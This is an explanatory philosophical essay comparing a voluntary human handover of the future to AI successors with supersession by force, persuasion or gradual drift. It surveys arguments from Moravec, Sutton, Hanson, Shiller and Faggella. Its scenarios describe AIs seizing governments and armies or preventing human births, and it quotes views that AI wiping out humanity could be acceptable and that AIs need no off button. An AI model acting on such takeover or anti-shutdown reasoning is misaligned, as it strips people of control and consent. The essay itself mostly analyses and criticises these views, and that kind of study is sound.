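# Voluntary handover to AI successors compared with being superseded against human will

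## What separates a handover from a supersession

An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of AI systems, that takes humanity's place in deciding the future. None exists yet, but people have argued for decades over whether to prevent or welcome one. Supporters include the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children"; the computer scientist Richard Sutton; and the writer Daniel Faggella, who uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so capable and morally valuable that humans should want it to determine the future. Some critics doubt that a machine's existence could have any value in itself. Others accept that it could but still object, because people would lose control of the future without having had a real choice.

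That last objection is about how successors come to power, whatever they turn out to be like. In a voluntary handover, humans knowingly choose to transfer the future to AI successors and are free to refuse. In a supersession, AI successors take humanity's place without valid human consent, through force, deception or drift (a long run of small changes that nobody decided on as a whole). Consent is valid when the person giving it is competent, informed and free to refuse, and valid consent changes what others may do. A patient's consent, for example, permits surgery that would otherwise be assault. It is much less clear whether humanity's consent could similarly permit its own succession.

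Some people who speak well of AI succession don't have a voluntary handover in mind. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, predicts ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Someone who thinks succession is desirable can still ask people whether they want it and accept a refusal. But someone who thinks it is inevitable expects it to happen whatever people answer, so asking them would be at most a courtesy.

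### Transfer of control and replacement

"Succession" can mean a transfer of control, in which humans go on living but no longer make the decisions that shape the future, or a replacement, in which humans cease to exist and AI successors remain.

Each outcome has its own supporters. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. In a mild form, it is a proposal about government, for example that AI systems nobody can bribe should do much of the work bureaucracies do now. In a strong form, it is the view that humans should not make choices at all, about the world or even about their own lives. Experiential successionism concerns who has the experiences that make the world matter. According to this view, a universe with only AIs, and no humans or animals, could still be good, and perhaps better than ours. That presupposes digital minds, computer systems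 for which things can go well or badly. Control successionism does not, since someone can want AI to govern because it would be wiser, without believing that it feels anything.

A person can therefore support giving AI control without supporting the replacement of humans, or the reverse. The commentary *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and warns that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims fit human ones. It expects affairs to go better as a result and says humans' own "effective control of the situation" might increase, which is no reason for humans to disappear. Conversely, a last human generation could make every decision itself until it died, then leave the world to digital minds.

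The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses more exact terms for what people might lose while still alive. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. "Incapacitation" is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and social ties. "Domination" is AI systems having illegitimate power over people. A transfer of control disenfranchises people but need not incapacitate them, since they could be comfortable, busy and well loved in a world whose direction they no longer affect. Extinction is a separate matter, although Bales notes that it would plausibly bring disenfranchisement too.

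Whether a transfer of control would also be domination depends on what makes power legitimate, and consent is one possible answer. Bales borrows the political theorist Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the team's training and decides who plays where. The coach has a good deal of power over the players, but they have agreed to it and it serves their interests, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales stays mostly neutral on what legitimacy requires. Because the players both consent and benefit, the example leaves open which of the two makes the coach's power legitimate, or whether both are needed.

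It also matters how much people have to give up before control has passed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to set goals again later. The paper adds that control exists at several levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. On this account, a government that lets AI systems run the power grid, or even draft the budget, has only delegated, provided it can still change what the systems are for. Control passes, in the sense relevant here, when humans can no longer reset the goals. The paper also points out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, in which case there would be no successor.

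It also matters which humans decide. Bales defines disenfranchisement as a loss to the species, so a world subject to the whims of one human dictator does not qualify, however little say everyone else has. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes an authoritarian leader who uses advanced AI to dominate the world and then, before dying, passes control to an AI successor. The leader freely chooses that transfer and understands it, but for the rest of the population it is still a supersession.

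### Two meanings of "humanity"

The word "humanity" is a further source of confusion. It ordinarily means the species Homo sapiens, so human extinction happens when the last member of the species dies. Many writers on the long-term future mean something broader. Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that they use "human" to cover both Homo sapiens and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants are another species or not biological. *‘Humanity’*, a survey of the term by Finneron-Burns, a philosopher who works on extinction, gives other examples of this broader use. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to.

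If "humanity" is defined broadly enough to include our successors, Homo sapiens could disappear without human extinction. Torres (2025) concludes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction while holding opposite views. One wants to preserve our species, while the other is indifferent to its survival or wants a superior successor to replace it, and counts that successor as a continuation of humanity. Torres classifies the second view as a kind of "pro-extinctionism", though its holders would presumably reject the label because they don't consider such a replacement to be human extinction.

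The choice of meaning also affects how people classify an AI takeover. Greaves and MacAskill discuss it among futures in which extinction does not happen. In their scenario, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans in virtually every domain) eliminates humans or permanently suppresses them, then settles the stars with a vast workforce that might consist almost entirely of AIs. Those AIs might well have moral status, so how their lives went would count. Greaves and MacAskill treat takeover as a possible catastrophe, but say the value of the resulting world would depend in considerable part on the ruling system's goals. Their estimate does not consider whether anybody had agreed to its rule.

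Finneron-Burns accepts neither meaning as it stands. She tests the narrow one by imagining a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, or a dependence on technology so complete that people lose their intelligence. Homo sapiens would survive, but she suspects that many would say humanity had not. If that is right, what we call humanity includes certain abilities and achievements, but conscious machines might have all of these too. In response, she considers Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos, where it makes no difference who makes the art and the discoveries, and what matters to us, who feel kinship with our own kind. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Under that definition, replacement by AI ends humanity even if the machines can do everything that humans can.

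She concedes that anyone who includes bodies in the definition of humanity must explain why they matter, and an appeal to kinship will not persuade people who feel none. Under her definition, if control passed to AI successors and humans slowly lost the ability to think for themselves, humanity would be over even with billions of people still alive.

How we define "humanity" doesn't settle whether choice matters. Someone who uses the word broadly can call a replacement survival and still object to how it happened. Someone who uses it narrowly would have to call even a unanimous vote for replacement a vote for extinction, and might or might not think people have the right to cast it. "Replacement" is the safer word whenever Homo sapiens disappears, because it leaves open whether humanity has disappeared too.

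### Four routes to the same successors

Most discussions of takeover are a poor guide to the value of choice, because they describe AIs that take power against human will and are also bad successors. Bales, for example, assumes for his purposes that the AIs are unconcerned with human flourishing. If such AIs seized power, there would be much to regret besides the seizure. To find out what choice adds, we have to compare cases where the same successors take over with and without human consent.

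Suppose the successors are digital minds who live well and govern wisely, and that the later world is the same however it comes about, with the same discoveries, art and amount of happiness. It could come about in four ways.

In Vote, people learn what the successors are like and what giving way to them would involve. They could say no, and the successors would respect that. After deliberating for a long time, perhaps for generations, the people agree.

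In Takeover, the AIs seize power despite human resistance, and nobody dies in the process. This is close to what Bales means by takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity.

In Persuasion, the AIs set out to win everyone's agreement and succeed. Unlike in Vote, the parties who stand to inherit run the campaign, and they argue far better than anyone in their audience. The case leaves open whether their arguments are good. Bales observes in a note that AI systems could exercise power in a similar way, by shaping human preferences and beliefs. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

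In Drift, people accept each small step and nobody decides on the whole. The idea comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the abrupt takeovers that writers on AI safety usually discuss. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken the means by which people steer all three, such as voting and consumer choice. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an approving commentary, quotes their summary of the cause, which is that machines become more competitive than humans in almost every role, and humans can lose their influence without any "coordinated power-seeking" by the AIs.

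Each case has one version for control and one for replacement.

| Case | Transfer of control | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | People agree to give up the deciding role and live on under the successors | People agree to have no more children, and the last generation lives out its natural span |
| Takeover | AIs seize governments, armies and markets, and everyone lives on | AIs make further births impossible against people's will, and nobody dies early |
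| Persuasion | AIs talk everyone into giving up the deciding role | AIs talk everyone into having no more children |
| Drift | Firms, courts and ministries pass to AIs one at a time | People have fewer children, each for private reasons, until there are none |

Vote is meant to be a clear voluntary handover, and Takeover a clear supersession. Drift is a supersession by the definition above, even though people said yes at every step. Persuasion could be either, depending on whether agreement reached this way is valid consent.

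The cases exclude killing so that we can judge how much the missing choice matters. If the AIs in Takeover murdered eight billion people, Takeover would be far worse than Vote on almost any moral view, whether or not the choice mattered. Even without killing, people in Takeover still suffer fear and defeat, and in its replacement version they cannot have children they wanted, which wrongs each of them apart from any loss to humanity. These individual injuries may account for some of the judgment that Takeover is worse than Vote.

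A reader may also doubt that the successors can be the same in both cases. AIs that seize power have shown that they are willing to seize it, which looks like a flaw in their character. If the successors in Vote were equally willing, a refusal would have led to a takeover, so the vote would not have been free. "The same successors" therefore has to mean successors who fare equally well and run the world equally well once they have it, even though they would have behaved differently beforehand. Someone who thinks that a successor's past conduct reduces its worth will see a difference between the cases that is not strictly about human choice.

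Being able to refuse protects people against successors who are not what they seem. The set-up also leaves out this benefit by fixing the successors' quality in advance, and in practice it may be the most important thing left out. Even if choice turned out to add nothing between Vote and Takeover, it could still be indispensable in a world where nobody can guarantee the successors' quality.

The first question is what human choice adds if the successors and their world are the same either way. Choice might have value of its own, or it might only avoid the wrong that force would have done. The second is which moral theories imply that choice adds anything. If only the goodness of the later world matters, the cases are hard to tell apart. Theories of extinction divide between the equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad, and the further-loss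 view, on which what is missing afterwards also counts. The two views may have different implications for the replacement versions. The third question is what counts as choosing, since the people in Persuasion all agreed to the whole handover, while the people in Drift agreed to every part of it.

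## The view that AI systems are humanity's children

Most parents expect their children to outlive them, to disagree with them and in time to run the world, and few regard this as a defeat. Some computer scientists and futurists think people should feel the same way about AI successors. Their reasoning, the argument from descent, goes like this:

- Premise 1: AI systems come from us. We build them, and they carry our culture.
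- Premise 2: We accept that our biological descendants will differ from us and take over from us.
- Premise 3: Descendants do not deserve a colder welcome merely because they are AIs.
- Conclusion: We should accept that AI descendants will differ from us and take over from us.

Defenders of the argument seldom state Premise 3 explicitly, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The phrase "take over" is also ambiguous, since a daughter can take over the family firm when her mother retires or by locking her mother out. Premise 2 is plausible because readers think of the retirement.

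### What the argument's defenders say about consent

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec based the argument mainly on culture. He wrote that our distant ancestors owed almost everything to their genes, but that we also depend on a growing mass of information in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, that culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and looked forward to it, though he described the human race in that future as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". To usurp is to take power without any right to it, so the word fits a forced takeover much better than a voluntary handover.

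Moravec spoke about consent more directly in 1995, in *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* profile by the science fiction writer Charles Platt. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec first answered that they would get used to it. He then said he was only suggesting "that we give people a choice", and that the market would provide it. People could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot. Later they could upgrade to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious, and finally to one clever enough to explain to its owners why they should not do what they want.

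Each of those purchases is voluntary, but the takeover Moravec predicted in the same interview would begin when a company goes out of business and leaves a research division running in space. The unsupervised machines there would compete, evolve and surpass those on Earth, and eventually they would want the planet. Moravec expected this takeover to be "swift and painless". People do not agree to it by buying household robots, so it would be a supersession.

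The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, borrowed Moravec's phrase but imagined a different route, in which people would turn themselves into machines by replacing worn-out organs, then adding devices to their brains, and then replacing the brains. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". If the successors are later stages of people now alive, consent looks like a medical decision that each patient can make separately. But Minsky also expected people to build entirely new minds, and he asked how many we should make and who should decide what they are like. He left both questions open, and did not ask whether people who stayed as they were would have to agree to any of it. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three-quarters of the people he polled seemed to think human lives were already too long, while his scientist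 friends wanted centuries more. This evidence is thin and concerns long life rather than succession, but it suggests that the people keenest on such changes may be unusual.

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for the behaviour of the person and their descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards love, art, law, democracy and liberty, among others, and that AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on. Because natural selection favours instincts that make us favour our descendants, even very strange ones, he considers an instinct to fight AIs a huge evolutionary mistake.

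Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because a population in space would eventually outnumber the one at home and might kill it. He grants that taking sides might make sense once both populations exist. But he argues that before anyone has left, both are only possible descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one of them. The essay's subtitle is a call to free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. That choice belongs to the AIs, and the argument from natural selection applies whether or not humans agree to be succeeded.

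Richard Sutton has returned to the comparison several times. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, he suggested that we might sometimes regard AIs as citizens rather than tools, and that people should not resist their rise. He was blunter in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He asked whether, "when you have a child," you would want a button to turn it off if it did the wrong thing. The essay's writer then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA. He thought that outcome would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back, and he did not make this conditional on anyone's agreement.

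Yet Richard Sutton has also given the clearest endorsement of consent of any of these writers. Near the end of a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This endorsement is hard to reconcile with his answer about extinction. He also told Patel that succession is inevitable, and that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. People would still have that choice about how to feel after losing any say over what happens.

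His statements in 2026 are gentler. In the abstract of his February talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he recommends meeting AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure, and prefers decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. He does not mention consent there. In another interview that year, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a host wondered whether humans would become irrelevant if his AI project succeeded. Sutton said he did not think so at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them. Perhaps he usually pictures AIs as children who grow up alongside their parents.

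The button is a fair challenge to anyone who would create a digital mind and treat it as an appliance, but it shows less about power. Parents have no such button, but they can keep a toddler away from the stove and refuse a teenager the car, and the police can step in if a grown child turns violent. Moravec himself thought robots would need policing. He wanted laws programmed into robot-run companies, antitrust rules to break up the dangerously large ones, and ways to suppress rogues, physically if necessary. The freedom we grant grown children is also the freedom to run their own lives, not their parents' lives, so even if AI systems have a child's right not to be switched off, it doesn't follow that they have a right to govern us.

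### Is fear of AI a prejudice against strange descendants?

Hanson has also accused people who worry about AI of "othering" it, and says that words like "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for their attitude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this charge in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In his rough reconstruction, worried people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson believes they are wrong on both counts. If he is right, their extra fear is just arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

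Carlsmith replies that nearly everything depends on whether they are wrong. People such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI risk, are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs and do not mind that AIs are made of silicon. Fearing someone for being different is also not always a vice. A man who enjoys murder differs from his neighbours, and they have good reason to keep him from gaining power.

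Hanson expects AIs to be no more dangerous than people, partly because developers will design them to fit into jobs and social roles that humans have shaped, which should give them roughly human values, and partly because laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws both conclusions too quickly. An AI might do well in a human economy without having values much like ours, and the laws that protect people from violence may not hold if AIs have most of the hard power.

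Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and accident rather than reflection, and that with or without AI they will keep changing until our biological descendants seem alien to us. Carlsmith points out that if this is true, and if those descendants would build a world we would find worthless even after thinking it through, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer them as well, rather than a reason to worry less about AIs. He is uneasy about that conclusion, because controlling the values of future people looks like a kind of tyranny, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

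Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since almost any creature is glad of whatever process gave it its values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we had not interfered with them. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, if they understood what we now think and why. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

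Only half of this dispute matters for the comparison between Vote and Takeover. The successors live well and govern wisely in both cases, so nobody has to worry about their values. The objection to AIs overthrowing governments remains, because that happens in Takeover. We can check whether this objection is prejudice by putting humans in the AIs' place. If a group of brilliant people under thirty seized every government on Earth and then ruled superbly, their parents would object to the coup, and nobody would accuse them of intolerance towards the young. Hanson's charge does apply to someone who would vote no in Vote only because the successors were strange.

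A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had missed part of Hanson's point, that AIs may not act as a bloc. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they do not, because they have little in common besides being clever. If AIs are similarly divided, a revolt of all the AI children against all their human parents is less likely than the standard stories suggest. This affects how probable Takeover is, but does not make it more acceptable if it occurs.

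### Cultural descent and genetic descent

Another objection to Hanson is that AIs are not our descendants in the sense his argument needs. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that his definition of "genes" wrongly includes memes, the units of culture that people copy from each other. Humans carry many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. Machines will probably inherit our memes, but they will not inherit our DNA unless somebody goes to considerable trouble to preserve it. If machines displace humans, the genetic line ends, so resistance on its behalf is competition between lineages rather than an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also make the gut bacteria we excrete our descendants, and nobody thinks we should put their interests first.

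The objection refutes the word "literally" and the claim about an evolutionary mistake. It is less effective against the moral argument, because people do not have to care about what natural selection favours. Adoptive parents share no more DNA with their children than with most strangers, yet the children are still their heirs. But cultural descent alone gives little entitlement, since a teacher's pupils are her cultural descendants and have no claim on her property.

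Genes may also matter because they limit how much children's values can differ from their parents'. An anonymous commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, was reasonably sure that his own children would never seem monstrous to him. He argued that DNA keeps human values within bounds, whereas nothing comparable limits a machine's. But those bounds are wide. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even if they were our kin. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. We accept descendants who differ from us as long as they are not monstrous, and the four cases meet that condition only because they assume good successors.

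### How far AI succession resembles parenthood

When people accept that their children will take over, they take for granted that the children will have good character and that the process will be familiar. Vote and Takeover preserve different amounts of that process.

Parents usually choose to have children, and someone chooses to build the AIs in both Takeover and Vote, so the choice to create them does not by itself distinguish the two cases. But choosing to have a child does not mean consenting to whatever the child later does, such as throwing the parents out of their house. In Vote, unlike in Takeover, people also agree to be succeeded, at a point when the successors already exist and can be examined.

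Children also grow up under their parents' care. Moravec said the machines of the 1980s needed the attention a newborn needs, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who likes Moravec's formulation, considers in The Technium how to raise such children. Patel similarly argued to Sutton that parents should not plan a child's whole career, but do try to bring up someone honest who will refuse to do harm. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel replied that parents educate their children without having settled that question.

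A long upbringing also lets parents find out what their children are like and hand over responsibility gradually, taking it back if things go badly. There might not be much time to do this with AIs. Minsky thought we could design mind children to think a million times faster than we do. At that rate, an eighteen-year childhood would last less than ten minutes. Vote keeps the period of supervision, since people can deliberate for generations and the successors will wait, whereas in Takeover the AIs decide when it ends.

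When children grow up, their parents keep their rights and property. A woman whose daughter becomes prime minister still owns her home and still has a vote. Moravec imagined something similar for humanity, with a tax on automated companies paying everyone a pension from birth. In the control version of Vote, people could set terms of this kind before agreeing, but they would then depend on the successors to honour them, so Carlsmith's doubt about law without power applies. Elderly parents also depend on younger people, but if their own children cheat them they can turn to courts that those children do not run, which humans who had handed over the courts could not do. In Vote, people therefore keep their rights and property only as far as the successors are trustworthy, which the case assumes. In Takeover, people lose their political rights at once and keep their homes only if the AIs let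 them.

Overlap between generations is harder to assess. Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. But adults die of old age whether or not they have children, and other humans remain after them, whereas in the replacement versions no humans remain. The last generation in Vote overlaps with its heirs and lives out its natural span, like a couple who adopt instead of having a baby. In Takeover the AIs prevent any further births, which is more like an adopted child making sure that his parents never have another. Human children who might still be born are also our descendants by anyone's definition, so a duty to favour descendants cannot justify preventing their birth. Hanson's own comparison with space suggests the same, since letting people leave Earth does not require everyone to leave.

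The comparison is weakest on who the parents are. People throughout the population have children, but a few companies build the most capable AIs, and most people have no part in it. Hanson could answer that everyone contributes through culture. But a man whose old letters end up in an AI's training data has not decided to have a child, and nobody consulted him about its upbringing. Some of the people who do take part seem wary of actual parents. In the essay excerpted on Slashdot, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports hearing AI researchers say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Lanier thinks few people hold this belief, but those who do have great influence.

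Sutton responds that most people have little influence over anything large, including nuclear weapons and their own governments. He is right, so ordinary people would lose less in Takeover than talk of "humanity's control" implies. But they could still have a claim to be asked. Sutton also told Patel that people have much more control over their own lives and families than over the universe, and they would lose some of that control in the replacement version of Takeover, which restricts who may have children. Vote gives people who had no part in making the successors a say in whether to accept them, and in that respect it is more like adoption than birth.

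The analogy therefore supports welcoming only those heirs who come to power roughly as children do. It is a good reply to people who would reject AI successors merely for being strange or for surpassing us, since our children may also be strange and surpass us. It does not justify Takeover, because parents do not accept being overthrown by their children either. If Hanson is right that AIs will inherit our attachment to law, democracy and liberty, they should also see what is wrong with seizing power.

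Still, the family analogy does not show that a handover needs a vote, since no generation formally agrees to give way to the next. Parents who tried to stop an adult child from ever leading a life of its own would wrong that child, so the analogy counts against a permanent human veto over the freedom of digital minds, though not against a veto over their ruling us. Parents can do without a vote because the young take over gradually, under rules that bind them too, and because the parents will die anyway. Humanity has no fixed lifespan and could go on deciding its own future for a very long time. Nothing like old age obliges it to hand over to AI successors, so people would have to agree to the handover for it to happen without force or deception.

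## The view that better successors deserve the future

Some arguments for succession hold that the future should go to AIs because they would live better lives than humans, matter more, or make better decisions. These arguments don't depend on any family feeling toward the AIs, so they would work just as well if the AIs came from another planet.

Anyone who argues that better successors deserve the future must decide what should happen if humans refuse to hand it over. One possibility is that successors may take over only once we agree, and must wait until then. Another is that our agreement is merely convenient, in which case the argument for a voluntary handover also supports superseding us against our will, although a voluntary handover would be more pleasant.

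### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should one day arrange its own extinction so that artificial creatures can use the planet's resources. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, love, creativity and whatever free will we have. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults. Evolution selected for traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we age, want things we cannot have, and treat outsiders cruelly. Artificial creatures could instead be wise, loyal, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

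Shiller then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make later generations much better off whenever this requires a comparatively small sacrifice, even if doing so changes who will exist. The last clause addresses a well-known puzzle. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who live with the results of a bad climate policy would never have existed under a good one. If their lives are worth living, the bad policy has not made them worse off. Most people still think it wrong to wreck the climate for our own gain. Shiller agrees, and calls the idea behind this judgment the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations, whoever they turn out to be, would lose far more than we gain.

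Shiller's main argument is that anyone who accepts nonmaleficence should accept beneficence too. Our choices can hardly make particular people in the far future worse off, since those people would not exist if we chose differently, so the two principles can't easily be separated by saying that harming people is worse than failing to help them. A duty not to harm future generations must therefore be a duty not to choose a population with less well-being over one with more, and that is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the better-off population. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects does some harm along with the good, so we could justify almost none of them if we counted only the harms.

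One might answer that we must not make the future worse than it is on course to be, but need not make it better. Shiller replies in a footnote that the future is not on any such course when its whole shape depends on our choices. This reply is less convincing for replacement than it would be for many policies, because people will go on having children if nobody does anything unusual, and that seems a reasonable baseline.

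Shiller compares his principle with procreative beneficence, Julian Savulescu's view that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices about human reproduction in mind, but Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child if its life would be better than a biological child's, since it does not matter morally that the child is made of silicon. He prefers his own principle because it counts every later generation as well as the next one, and a perpetual utopia would give us a much stronger reason to act than one fortunate child. He also argues that the land, energy and raw materials that support humans could support artificial creatures who get more out of them. Once we can design such creatures, he concludes, we should let our species end and devote the resources to them.

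Shiller places strict limits on this conclusion. He rejects forcing replacement on anyone and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end through generational replacement, or shrink as each generation had fewer children than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He would not bar anyone from having natural children, because a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final decision with each person. He takes no position on whether replacement is an obligation, and allows that we might do nothing wrong by carrying on. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do as a species. His position is close to the replacement version of Vote.

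Shiller considers three objections. One is that imperfection makes our lives deeper, and that a life without obstacles would be happy but meaningless. He grants that obstacles can be good for us, but thinks it very unlikely that evolution has given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If artificial creatures do need some weaknesses, we can choose which ones to give them based on what is useful.

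Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects it to be easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. This is partly a forecast about technology and could be wrong.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, that humans have been terrible for natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to add variety. If the survival of the species still seems important, he would keep a token number of humans in small communities. That concession makes the proposal less drastic, but the survival of other people's children may not console people who want their own.

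In Shiller's argument from beneficence, consent matters only because overriding it adds to what we lose. His principle applies when we would lose comparatively little, and forcing people to stop having children would increase the loss. But the loss is compared with a benefit that, on his account, might continue for every generation to come. The grief of one generation that wanted children and could not have them is small compared with a perpetual utopia. A defender can reply that the principle is about what we should give up, not what AIs should take from us. Yet Shiller also calls the moral distinction between doing and allowing "highly suspect", and without that distinction it is hard to explain why an AI may let humans fill the future with worse lives than it could have arranged.

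So the right to reproductive autonomy has to rule out force, and Shiller adds that right as a separate premise. This is reasonable, since many people think both that we should give more to charity and that charities may not take our money without permission. But in that case the successors' better lives give us a reason to agree to the handover, while their duty to ask us first has a separate basis.

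### What makes a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella is more concerned with how far minds could develop than with the faults of human bodies. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, a conversation published by the journalist John Koetsier, Faggella said that humans experience far more richness than the wiggling amino acids we came from, and presumed that there is as much richness again above us, which a worthy successor would reach. He requires this successor to exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and he thinks its greater moral value follows from these. A *WIRED* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes his best-known formula, that "you would gladly prefer" this intelligence, rather than humanity, to determine the future path of life.

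Moral value may not follow from capability. A machine might run a galaxy superbly and feel nothing, so other writers set further conditions. The cosmologist Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition in the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* also considers consciousness, and asks whether the AIs would be distinct individuals or more like a hive mind, and whether they would care about art and philosophy. Its author expects even an AI that only wants paperclips to study physics, since physics helps it make them, but does not expect every human interest to emerge this way.

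These criteria all describe what the successor is like, so an AI could satisfy every one of them and still have seized power. Faggella's formula considers what we *would* prefer, but doesn't require that anyone ask us. People can be glad of a surprise party nobody asked them about, but they may object to surgery done without their consent, even if they would have chosen it.

Faggella told Koetsier that he does not believe building AI as fast as possible will automatically produce a worthy successor. He sorts opinions on a grid of three destinations and three ways of reaching them. The destinations are preserving humanity as it is, progressing with humans still at the centre, and ascending to something beyond us. The ways of reaching them are strict control, collaboration between nations, and open development with no regulation. He placed himself at collaboration and ascension, though he thought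 it might make sense to stay with a human-centred future for a while first, and he wanted enough coordination to avoid an arms race. This approach would make an accidental or reckless succession less likely. But treaties between governments do not establish that their populations consent, and someone can want a careful transition without wanting anyone to be able to veto it.

Faggella's supporters want different things, some of which involve much more choice than others. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. Others wanted descendants who leave humanity behind. A biologist proposed asking AI to work out how to merge with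 us and then letting it control its own evolution and, by extension, ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it acceptable for no humans to survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that AI could simply remain a tool, Faggella replied that most people there disagreed.

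People can at least choose individually whether to merge with a machine, but those who refuse can still be harmed, as the biologist's forecast shows. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the label draws attention away from the people who refuse. In Torres's view, many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by separate AIs but still want posthumans to replace our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. If so, knowing that someone rejects "AI succession" tells us little about whether they would let everyone else decide.

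### Handing the decisions to better decision-makers

A successor might also deserve power because it would use that power better than we would, whether or not its own life was better than ours. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes this case. Its author, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The essay recommends handing over control of most high-stakes decisions, for three reasons.

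- Virtue: evolution was indifferent to morality, but developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, so there is less of a limit on how compassionate or honourable they could be. The author suspects that Anthropic's AI model Claude, if it were coherent enough for the job, would make better decisions than most presidents.
- Intelligence: a world with superintelligence will face very hard problems, such as how to divide up space without wasting most of it on competition, or how to stop small groups from threatening whole civilisations.
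- Speed: technology may change so fast that even the quickest human could not decide in time.

The AIs should also be reflective, meaning they think hard about ethics and change their aims when there are good arguments for doing so. Otherwise they might lock in today's moral beliefs, and few of us would want the ancient Egyptians to have locked in theirs.

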